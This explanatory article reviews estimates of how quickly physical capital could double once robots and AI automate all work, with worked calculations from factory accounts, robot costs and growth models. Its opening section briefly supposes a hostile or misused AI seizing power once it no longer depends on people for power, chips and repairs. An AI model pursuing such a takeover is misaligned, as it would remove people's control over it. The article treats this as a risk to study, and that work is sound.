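# How fast physical capital could double after full automation: the estimates, the record and the disputes

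## What a doubling time of physical capital measures

An industrial explosion is a period in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical output grows far faster than ever before. No such period has occurred, and it would require machines that can do all the work people now do, including manual work. The main question is how fast physical capital could double if such machines existed. Physical capital, or the capital stock, is the machines, buildings, vehicles, robots and infrastructure in use at a given moment. Published answers range from days to decades. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, gives days or weeks as the limit of feasible technology. Output now takes decades to double, and that pace changes little in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a very preliminary economic model.

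The doubling time affects how long physical limits would hold back a hostile or misused AI. An AI system that depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs will need them until there are enough robots to do that work. Many routes to an AI takeover depend on control of new physical infrastructure, as Forethought points out, so faster growth in that infrastructure could make a takeover possible sooner. The doubling time also affects how much a country gains from a head start over a rival. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a country with a two-year head start, which would produce four times as much as its rival if production doubled every year. With a doubling time of 20 years, it would produce only about 7% more.

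### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the fraction by which a quantity grows in a given time, and a doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at that rate. Growth rates come in two forms, and the difference matters once growth is fast. A yearly rate compares the end of a year with its start. Something that grows 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years. A continuous rate describes growth that compounds at every moment, and the doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. At a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the doubling time is 10 months. Misreading that 0.8 as a rise of 80% over the year would give 14 months.

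| Rise over one year | Continuous rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.03 | 23 years |
| 9% | 0.09 | 8 years |
| 30% | 0.26 | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 123% | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 300% | 1.39 | 6 months |

### Four quantities that can double

A claim that "robots could double every year" can refer to the number of robots in existence, the number made per year, the whole capital stock or the size of the economy measured in money. These can grow at very different rates.

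The stock of a single product is the number of units in use. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 new robots that year. The stock grew by only about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 of the new robots must have made up for old ones that left service.

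The production rate is the number of units made per year. Installations of industrial robots rose 11% in 2025, a little faster than the stock, but the gap between the two growth rates can be much larger. If a plant ships 1,000 robots every year, production doesn't grow at all, yet the stock doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in the second year. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. The stock grows at the same rate as production only after production has grown at a steady rate for some time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that yearly production of humanoid robots, a small product category, doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025.

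The whole capital stock is harder to double than the stock of a new product, which can grow very quickly by drawing steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the economy. If everything is to double, the steel mills and power stations must double too. The literature does not always distinguish these two kinds of doubling. Forethought defines its "robot doubling time" as the time to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work, but estimates it partly from the value of all the capital in US manufacturing. It also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have doubled in about two years, as precedents. Those products grew using inputs from the rest of the economy, so they are weaker evidence of how fast the whole capital stock could double.

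One doubling time describes the whole capital stock only under balanced growth, in which all sectors expand at the same rate. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest such rate for an economy that keeps its production methods fixed and reinvests all its output. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), computes this rate and finds a doubling time of about a year. This figure applies to an economy already weighted towards machinery, metals and construction. In a reply to a reader, Binder distinguished this rate, which today's technology would allow once the equipment suited rapid growth, from the rate possible starting with the equipment that exists today. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and then two years to double again.

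Gross domestic product (GDP) is the money value of the goods and services an economy produces for final use in a year. If factories make twice as many machines and the price of a machine halves, their revenue does not change. Statisticians correct for falling prices, but the result depends on how much weight they give each good, and rapid automation would disrupt those weights. For this reason, Binder does not convert his results into GDP. He counts physical output instead, arguing that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. Human services such as childcare would also take a larger share of spending as manufactured goods became cheap, so GDP could grow more slowly than the stock of machines.

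The slow estimates mostly concern GDP or something close to it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's model has output about 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Part of the gap between that and a one-year doubling comes from what each side measures, but more of it comes from a disagreement about whether tasks that resist automation, the "weak links", would hold everything else back. Present data cannot settle this disagreement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and found no decisive evidence of it in July 2026.

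### How a factory copies itself

An invented example shows what sets the doubling time of capital. Suppose a robot-run factory costs $100 million and makes factory equipment worth $50 million a year after material and energy costs. Its capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed to produce one unit of value a year, is 2. Its payback time, the time it takes to produce value equal to its cost, is two years. If all the output goes into copies of the factory and every new machine starts work at once, capital grows at a continuous rate of 50/100, or 0.5 a year, and doubles in 1.4 years. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new machines start producing before the old ones have produced value equal to their cost.

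However, some of the capital stock wears out or leaves service each year and needs replacing. This share is called depreciation. If depreciation is 10% a year, $10 million of the factory's output goes to replacements and $40 million to additions. The growth rate falls to 0.4 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Utilisation, meaning how much of the time and how fully existing equipment runs, has the opposite effect. If the factory goes from running 80 hours a week to 160, it makes $100 million a year with the same machines. If the machines wear out at the same rate however much they run, replacements still cost $10 million, growth is 0.9 a year and capital doubles in about nine months. If they wear in proportion to use, replacements cost $20 million, growth is 0.8 and the doubling time is ten months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that wear doesn't depend on use. Assuming wear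 in proportion to use would lower its growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points with plants staffed around the clock, and by about 9 points if every plant ran every hour of the week. Both reductions are small compared with growth rates of 80% a year or more.

The calculations so far assume that the owners consume nothing. The reinvestment share is the fraction of output that goes into new capital instead of consumption. If the owners of the busier factory, with its $20 million of yearly wear, put half of its output, $50 million, into capital, $30 million is left for growth after replacements, and capital doubles in 28 months. If they instead replace what has worn out first and then reinvest half of the remaining $80 million, capital grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 21 months. A claim about "reinvesting half" should therefore specify whether it means half of output before or after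 replacements. Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output is 20 months, which is about what halving a growth rate of 0.8 would give.

The last term, lead time or lag, is the time between committing resources to a piece of capital and its first useful output. If the owners reinvest the full $80 million but each addition takes a year to come into use, the doubling time rises from 10 months to about 17.

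### Why labour limits growth today

Many real factories repay their cost within a few years, yet the world's capital stock does not double every few years, because real factories need workers. Firms can build machines in almost any quantity, but, as Binder puts it, "you cannot manufacture new workers". The invented factory had no human staff. If it needed 500 workers, its first copy would need 500 more. In an economy where most people who want a job have one, the new plant would have to hire them away from other firms, and total output would rise only by the difference between what they make in the new job and what they made in the old one.

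Binder notes that people in rich economies consume about four-fifths of output and that most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital. If the hypothetical factory kept only a fifth of its $100 million output, it would have $20 million, just enough to cover the yearly wear, and it would stop growing. If robots and computers could do the work, workers would be equipment too, and the factory could produce them itself.

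All of this depends on Binder's premise of an AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, and says that current systems are not close. Even if he is right about the robots, automation would remove the shortage of workers but would not determine how much people choose to consume rather than reinvest. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the output if humans stayed in control, and another replied that an arms race could absorb any amount of it. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics that can't be confirmed from production tables.

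### Counting doublings

Calculating how long growth to a given size will take requires the starting size as well as the doubling time. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Reaching ten million a year would take a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. That would take 9.3 years if production doubled every year, or about 4.6 years if it doubled every six months. Denain and Rivière warn that the recent six-month pace comes from a tiny and anomalous base, since most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing.

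The starting point matters as much as the rate. Twice as many robots at the start saves exactly one doubling time, whatever the target. Starting from 400,000 a year instead of 16,000 would save as much time as cutting the doubling time from a year to six months. And the real starting point is both uncertain and moving:

- Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites a count by the International Federation of Robotics of about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Starting from those alone adds 1.2 doublings.
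- For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100 and a claim by a Chinese industry alliance of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The gap is about two-thirds of a doubling.
- The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Four such quarters would make 64,000 a year, two doublings above the 2025 estimate, with 7.3 still to go.

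The number of robots in existence when production reaches ten million a year depends on how fast production grew. After steady one-year doublings, factories would have built about 14 million in total. After six-month doublings, they would have built about 7 million, because the earlier years contributed less.

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an automated sector that reinvests all its net output and also receives a fixed fraction of GDP each year as investment from the existing economy. Total output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old one. If the sector starts from nothing, that takes ln(1 + gk/s)/g years, where g is the sector's growth rate, k the capital-output ratio and s the fraction of GDP it receives. With an illustrative growth rate of 0.8, a capital-output ratio of 3 and investment of 5%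 of GDP a year, the automated sector's capital would eventually double every 10 months, but the first doubling of total output would take 4.9 years. Investing 10% of GDP instead would shorten that to 4.0 years without changing the long-run growth rate.

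## Estimates from payback times

The simplest estimates of the doubling time start from payback times. In their industrial explosion note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made two such calculations, one from the accounts of US manufacturing and the other from the price and earning power of a humanoid robot. Each gives an initial doubling time of about a year or less. The researcher Carl Shulman had made a similar argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

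Nobody has observed machines multiplying at this rate. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology plus cheap, abundant AI that can control robots and other equipment.

### The factory method

Forethought compares the value of physical capital in US manufacturing with the sector's annual value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials, energy and other bought-in goods. In 2022, the sector added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a payback time of about two years.

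Forethought gives both amounts in billions, citing the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, but they must be in trillions. US manufacturing corporations already held $1.17 trillion of property, plant and equipment in late 2000, according to FRED's *Quarterly Financial Report*. The construction industry alone had $458 billion of fixed assets in 2022, according to the Bureau's data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. The error doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio.

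With compounding, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. However, value added includes the money for replacing worn-out equipment. If 10% of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise to 1.8 years. Forethought's round figure of two years is therefore reasonable for today's equipment if labour is free and all the output goes into new capital.

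Labour would not be entirely free, because robots cost money. Forethought puts labour at very roughly half the cost of producing capital, expects robots to cost less than that, and thinks that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of robots. But if robots cost as much as the workers they replaced, output would have to double to make up the loss. A plant that now runs 80 hours a week could double its output by running day and night, but a steel mill or refinery that already does so could not. Forethought also treats construction time as a small correction, because ambitious companies have built large factories in under a year.

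The biggest adjustment is for better management. Forethought suggests that very capable AI running the equipment and robots could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to between six months and a year. The table shows how much each assumption matters once growth compounds, before depreciation.

| Assumption about US manufacturing | Value available for new capital, per year | Payback time | Doubling time |
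|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 figures, free labour | $2.6 trillion | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Half of value added pays for robot labour | $1.3 trillion | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| The same, with three times the operating hours | $3.9 trillion | 1.4 years | 12 months |
| Free labour, AI doubles output | $5.2 trillion | 1.0 years | 9 months |
| Free labour, AI quadruples output | $10.4 trillion | 6 months | 4 months |

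Forethought bases the factor of two to four on indirect evidence from studies of how much workers and firms differ in productivity. Those studies suggest a factor of six, which Forethought lowers because new factories are hard to build quickly. But the doubling time of capital depends on output per dollar of equipment, which does not necessarily rise when output per worker does. AI could prevent breakdowns, reduce waste and schedule work better, but it could not make a furnace melt steel much faster than its design allows.

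The calculation also treats the average US factory as a stand-in for factories that make capital goods, such as machine tools. But much of US manufacturing output is food, medicine and fuel, and factories that make capital goods may repay their cost faster or slower than average.

Manufacturing also depends on power plants, mines, railways and roads, which the $5.4 trillion excludes. In 2022 the fixed assets of the whole US private sector were worth $66.4 trillion, according to CEIC, about twelve times as much. That total includes houses and offices, which an economy of machines would not need to double, but it would need to double its electricity supply and its mines. If a third of the value of a new machine came from such industries, and they needed $6 of capital for each dollar of value they add each year, the average capital-output ratio would be 3.4 instead of 2.1. Capital would then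 take 2.3 years to double instead of 1.4.

These proportions are invented. Finding the real ones requires input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Binder later used such tables and still found a doubling time of about a year. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method.

### The humanoid method

In its second calculation, Forethought estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. It assumes that robots able to do every physical task as well as a person appear tomorrow at today's prices, with unlimited AI to direct them. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought doubles the resulting figure because the robot would also be more productive than the average worker, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. Humanoids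 cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and Forethought uses $100,000. Dividing that by $240,000 gives a payback time of five months, which with compounding means a doubling time of 3.5 months.

This leaves out the cost of keeping the robot running. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), assumes a robot working continuously lasts three years and costs a third of its price to maintain each year. For a $100,000 robot, wear and maintenance would come to about $67,000 a year. Todd also put the cost of running the AI at up to $10 an hour at the time, or $88,000 a year for a robot that never stops. After both costs, about $85,000 of the $240,000 is left for building more robots, and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to about 10. Todd expects the AI cost to fall about threefold each year, so most of that increase would be temporary.

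One of Forethought's own corrections concerns the cost of the factories that make robots. A robot's price includes only a small part of that cost, because the maker spreads it over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, the maker must pay for a new factory out of one year's production, and the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it rises fivefold. Forethought considers that affordable, arguing that a robot would earn six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct multiple is 4.8, but the conclusion holds unless factories account for nearly all of a robot's price.

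How much this correction matters depends on that share, which Forethought doesn't estimate. If factories account for a fraction f of the $100,000, the payback time T, in years, satisfies

240T = 100 × (1 − f + 10f/T).

The left side is what the robot earns by time T, in thousands of dollars, and the right side is what it costs, including its share of a new factory. The payback time is 1.1 years if f is one-fifth, 1.6 years if f is one-half, and 2 years if factories account for the whole price. With compounding, capital would double in about 9, 13 and 17 months respectively.

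The other correction accounts for the extra cost of building quickly. Builders now take one to two years to build a factory, and a five-month doubling time would leave them only weeks. Forethought expects this to be very expensive, if it is possible at all, but expects little extra cost with a two-year doubling time. Together the two corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year or less by assuming that half the cost of making a robot is for human cognitive work, which AI would do for almost nothing. It cites no evidence for that share, and it gives the humanoid method less weight than the factory method.

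On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman used similar reasoning to reach a shorter doubling time. He supposed that a $50,000 robot could do a few hundred thousand dollars of factory work a year and so pay for itself within months. Capital costs would rise about tenfold if a factory had to pay for itself in one year instead of ten, but he expected savings from mass production, better technology and the removal of human cognitive labour to offset the increase, leaving a doubling time well under a year. These are round numbers from a conversation, but even without those savings, a robot that did $300,000 of work a year and cost $500,000, ten times the original price, would still pay for itself in 20 months.

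A more serious problem is that wages measure the value of labour when labour is scarce. A labourer's work is worth $40,000 a year because there are enough machines, materials and buildings for the labourer to use. If robots became as numerous as people while everything else stayed the same, an extra robot would add much less. Shulman himself said that the financial return on a robot would diverge from the rate at which machines can physically reproduce, and that the second is what matters. The five-month figure is a fair guide to how profitable the first few robots would be, but a much weaker guide to how fast a whole economy could grow, which is a good reason to prefer the factory method.

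### A year or a few years

Forethought gives two different estimates of the initial robot doubling time. The estimate is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix that contains the calculations, even though both methods there gave about a year or less. The appendix also lists reasons to expect faster growth in the real world, such as help from human workers and the use of existing factories. The last item on the list is that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two years, which may have raised the appendix's final estimate. A later calculation in the appendix goes back to one year.

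Over ten years, capital would grow about a thousandfold if it doubled every year and about tenfold if it doubled every three years. Davidson and Hadshar call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions, so neither doubling time is precise.

Still, the one-year estimate would have to be far off for doubling to take decades. On the 2022 figures, US manufacturing adds value equal to 48% of its capital each year. If labour were free and all the value left after replacements and other costs went into new capital, that remainder would have to fall to 7% of capital a year before the doubling time reached ten years. The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems, because both assume round-the-clock work and large gains from AI management. But even without those gains, the factory method gives a doubling time of 1.4 years, not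 counting depreciation.

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman responded to the worry that construction could never rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He argued that an economy with a thousand times as many robots and machines would also have a thousand times the capacity to build power plants. He accepted that legal limits on building are a significant obstacle in rich countries, but pointed to the speed of construction in China and Dubai and argued that governments would allow more building when the gains were much greater.

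### Cheaper robots and converted car plants

Cheaper robots would shorten the payback time. Todd starts from a price of about $100,000, with perhaps 10,000 robots made a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would bring the price down to about $10,000. A humanoid needs about a tenth of the material in a car, so Todd thinks a further tenfold fall to $1,000 is plausible, or $2,000 if the parts for fine motor control stay expensive.

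The hardware of a $10,000 robot would cost about $0.40 per hour of work over three years. Maintenance would roughly double that, and electricity would add about $0.03. Todd concludes that a humanoid would eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and perhaps less than $0.20. If a $10,000 robot still did $240,000 of work a year, it would pay for itself in about two weeks. But work would not stay that valuable if robots were so cheap, and the rest of the capital stock would not get cheaper as fast. Todd's prices are therefore more useful for estimating demand for robots than for estimating how fast physical capital could double.

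Todd and Shulman suggest that robot makers could start by taking over car factories. Todd multiplies 90 million cars a year by 1,500 kilograms each to get 135 billion kilograms of machinery. If converted factories could make half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would produce about 840 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, citing the American car companies that switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman also arrived at a billion robots a year by assuming that the car industry could produce a similar mass of robots.

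Converting existing factories to make robots would raise the rate of robot production without adding much to the capital stock. Further growth would need new factories. Todd calculates that, without conversion, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year. He guesses that highly capable AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than one would expect from history.

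A commenter on Todd's article argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on several layers of suppliers, and the commenter compared humanoid joints to the precision parts in surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which specialists still assemble by hand. The commenter expected scaling up to take 20 years. That forecast isn't based on data, but the point about suppliers is sound and counts against any estimate based only on final assembly. It counts less against the factory method, since US manufacturing as a whole includes many of the suppliers.

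### AI-directed human labour

The payback calculations apply once robots can do physical work without people. Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages, and the first needs no new robots:

- **AI-directed human labour:** AI plans the work and tells people what to do.
- **Fully autonomous robot factories:** robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories.
- **Nanotechnology:** very small machines build a wide range of structures, close to the limits that physics allows.

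Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill kept the same order in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a 2026 podcast episode.

AI-directed labour comes first because it requires only cognitive advances. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI system watched and gave advice. The video and audio could also help AI improve whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even in advanced factories, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. An untrained person with a headset could do skilled work if AI told them what to do.

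Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, a one-time gain equal to a little over three doublings. Forethought multiplies three factors to get 12, then rounds down.

| Factor | Forethought's multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | Two studies of differences between workers, which imply 1.6 and 1.9 for the very best |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Three papers on differences between firms, which imply 1.7 to 3.7 for top firms |
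| More manual workers | 2 | None; Forethought says the increase "could easily" be this large |

The studies measure how much workers and firms differ today, not whether coaching can close the gap. The worker figures describe someone three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best of 700 if performance is normally distributed. Some of that person's advantage may come from strength, dexterity or years of practice, which instructions through a headset can't supply. The evidence is also inconsistent. One of the studies behind the table finds that a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average, while the study that Forethought uses for its humanoid calculation finds twice the median.

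Similar doubts apply to firms. The best firms may have better equipment and staff as well as better management, so multiplying the firm factor by the worker factor may count some of the same gain twice. Forethought makes some allowance for equipment by using firms two standard deviations above the mean instead of three. Doubling the manual workforce would require as many people to move into manual work as already do it, which may be possible in a rich country with many office workers but would be much harder worldwide. The total gain ranges from 2.7 times, with the lowest figures for workers and firms and no extra manual workers, to 14 times, with the highest figures and a doubled manual workforce.

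Equipment also limits how far AI direction could raise output. If US manufacturing produced ten times as much with its existing $5.4 trillion of capital, its payback time would fall to two and a half months, much shorter than the year Forethought estimates for the later stage, when robots would do all the work. A tenfold gain would therefore probably need far more machinery, and the extra manual workers would need tools and somewhere to work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman gave a similar figure of five to ten times for raising workers around the world to the productivity of rich countries, but he called this a naive view that ignores the delay in building new tools for them.

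## Doubling times in aggregate growth models

Aggregate growth models treat all of an economy's machines, buildings and vehicles as a single stock of capital, whereas payback calculations start from one factory or one robot. Economists built these models to explain why output grows by a few per cent a year. If capital can replace workers, most of the models produce much faster growth.

### Growth with one kind of capital

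In a standard growth model, capital and labour produce output, and each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays fixed. If capital earns a third of all income, roughly its share today, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26% but doubles wear and tear, so growth from adding machines eventually stops.

If machines can do all the work, doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, and output doubles. Let K be the capital stock, A the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, s the reinvestment share and d depreciation. Output is AK. Owners add sAK of new capital each year and lose dK to wear, so capital grows at the continuous rate

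g = sA − d.

Suppose that each year $100 of capital produces $50 of output, so A is 0.5, and 8% of the capital wears out. If the owners reinvest all output, capital grows at a rate of 0.42 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If they reinvest half, it grows at a rate of 0.17 and doubles in 4.1 years. The table gives the doubling time for other values of A, with depreciation still at 8%.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A fifth reinvested |
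|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.1 years | 15 years | Capital shrinks |
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 4.1 years | 35 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 4 months | 9 months | 2.2 years |

The model explains why capital could keep growing without more workers, but the doubling time therefore depends on the values chosen for A, s and d. Evidence for A has to come from outside the model, such as from the manufacturing accounts that Forethought used or from models with many sectors.

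In their review of growth theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. They conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically unless A is very low or people save almost nothing, but they do not estimate A. Growth can also stay slow when people save more than that. In the table, capital takes 35 years to double when A is 0.5 and a fifth of output is reinvested.

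Trammell and Korinek also show that machines need to replace people only in making capital goods. If consumer goods still require human workers, and capital earns a third of the income in that sector, consumption grows a third as fast as capital. If capital doubled every 4.1 years, consumption would double about every 12. They report, from unpublished work, little evidence so far of an explosion led by capital goods in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment. That counts against an explosion already being under way, but we can infer little from it about what would happen after full automation.

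The formula leaves out construction lags, energy limits and adjustment costs (the extra costs of expanding quickly). Adding a one-year lag to the example with full reinvestment would lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 to 2.4 years.

### Falling computer prices in Hanson's model

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), by the economist Robin Hanson, presents an early model of this kind. Hanson separates computers from other capital and assumes that their price halves every two years. At first people do most jobs. Once computers are cheap enough to replace them, the number of machine workers can grow as fast as investors want, and annual growth in world output rises from 4.3% to 45%.

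The doubling times below are for world output. Hanson calculated the first four, and the last two come from putting other computer prices into his formula.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Computers complement people but don't replace them | 16 years |
| Computers do all jobs | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human, with a labour share of 5% instead of 25% | 27 months |
| Computers do all jobs, and each input's share of output is 20% higher | Under 6 months |
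| Computers do all jobs, and their price halves every four years | 2.8 years |
| Computers do all jobs, and their price never falls | 16 years |

Almost all the extra growth comes from cheaper computers. Hanson assumes that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, so adding machines at fixed technology cannot sustain growth. He assumes this to keep growth steady, but it has much the same effect as a shortage of land or energy.

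His other assumptions make growth faster. Capital never wears out, producers can make it instantly, and it starts work at once. Expanding quickly adds no extra cost. He also applies the fall in computer prices to every machine that replaces a worker. That is reasonable for office work, but a robot also needs motors, gears and a frame, which may not get cheaper as fast as chips. The 18-month figure is therefore weak evidence about how fast physical capital could double.

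Hanson also cited his own projection from economic history. Its median forecast was that world output would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That has not happened, though he had warned that the forecast was very uncertain.

### The 30% threshold

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the world's total output. That is about ten times the recent rate and would double output in less than 2.6 years. An appendix to Coefficient Giving's edition works through a model by the economist William Nordhaus that reduces to the one-capital formula once machines substitute well for people. Growth would then continue at sA − d even if technology stopped improving. With depreciation of 8%, passing 30% a year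 requires sA to exceed 0.34. If A is 0.5, owners must reinvest more than two-thirds of output.

Davidson acknowledges that such models leave out many possible bottlenecks, including regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, and the time physical experiments take, but argues that the incentives to remove them would be huge. Davidson adds that large economies have already grown at 10% a year, and that some businesses and biological populations grow faster than 30% a year. These examples make fast growth more plausible, though a growing business draws on the rest of the economy.

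He put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, but said he had spent very little time on the question. His overall probability of explosive growth by 2100 was about 30%, though in his main conclusion he claims only that it is above 10%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use nearly the same threshold, requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. A single jump in output would meet their definition, so they are not forecasting that capital would keep doubling every few years.

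In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, investment pays for both ordinary capital and AI workers, and technology stays fixed. Growth passes 30% a year if building an AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output reinvested. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices and an estimate of the brain's computing power. At that cost, reinvesting a fifth of output would be enough, or two-fifths if capital wore out at about 30% a year.

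The $15,000 covers an AI worker's computing but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots costing about $100,000 but leave them out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed one, the required reinvestment share would rise from 20% to 83%. If each robot and its computer did the work of three people by running day and night, the share would be 38%. So the model gives much stronger support for explosive growth from cheap AI office workers than from robots at that price.

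Erdil and Besiroglu consider construction lags and find that growth still passes the threshold when investment takes time to have an effect. They include no specific energy limit. They argue that critics who cite physical bottlenecks rarely say how much growth a given limit would allow, so these arguments do not rule out explosive growth. This criticism is fair, but models without mines or power stations cannot show that the bottlenecks are small. Erdil and Besiroglu still list physical bottlenecks among the main open questions and think high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

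### Land and energy

Some of the models include a fixed input, usually called land, which stands for all natural resources. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If that share were 5% and stayed constant, doubling the capital stock of a fully automated economy would raise output by 93% instead of 100%. In the earlier example, by the time capital had grown a thousandfold, A would fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and the doubling time would rise from 1.7 to 2.5 years. Scarce land would therefore take a long time to slow growth much.

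Eventually, though, growth would depend on better technology. Trammell and Korinek find that output would then grow 20 times as fast as technology if land's share is 5%. If technology improved by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year and double in 3.5 years. In a similar model in Davidson's appendix, land's share is 10% and output grows nine times as fast as technology, so the same 1% improvement would double output in nearly eight years.

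A constant share is an assumption. If machines cannot make up for scarce energy, energy will take a rising share of income and hold back everything else. Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth's surface in sunlight. A five-thousandfold increase is about 12 doublings, so if energy use grew in line with capital and doubled every 1.7 years, it would reach that limit in about 20 years. The comparison also doesn't account for how fast power stations could be built.

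### When AI also does the research

With technology (A) fixed, the one-capital formula gives a constant growth rate. If A rises, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

Ordinary technical progress would accelerate growth only slowly. If A started at 0.5 and rose by 2% a year, it would reach 0.61 after ten years, and the doubling time with full reinvestment would fall from 1.7 to 1.3 years. Automated research could make A rise much faster, because extra output would pay for more AI researchers as well as more machines.

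Whether this feedback grows or fades depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%. If AI does all research but production still needs people, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%. That pays for 1% more research, which eventually improves technology by about another third of 1%. Each round is smaller than the last, so growth does not take off.

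If machines also do the production, better technology raises output, which can be invested in more machines that raise output further. With land's share at 5%, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 20%. Increasing research by the same 20% then improves technology by almost 7%. Each round is larger than the last, so growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek's equations do not include the time needed to build the machines in each round. Taken literally, they imply infinite output at a finite date, so they must stop being accurate before then.

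Research automation could have large effects on its own if ideas are easier to find in computing than elsewhere. Estimates put productivity growth in semiconductors at about five times the growth in research effort, compared with a third for the economy as a whole. The ratio for software is also above one. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. But they warn that the need to run experiments one after another, or to get data from the wider economy, could hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

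According to Trammell and Korinek, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek, generalizes this feedback condition. In its model, better hardware and better software both increase the number of virtual researchers. Davidson and Korinek also worked on the earlier analyses, so the agreement among these models is not fully independent. The condition concerns whether growth accelerates and does not give the length of the first doubling.

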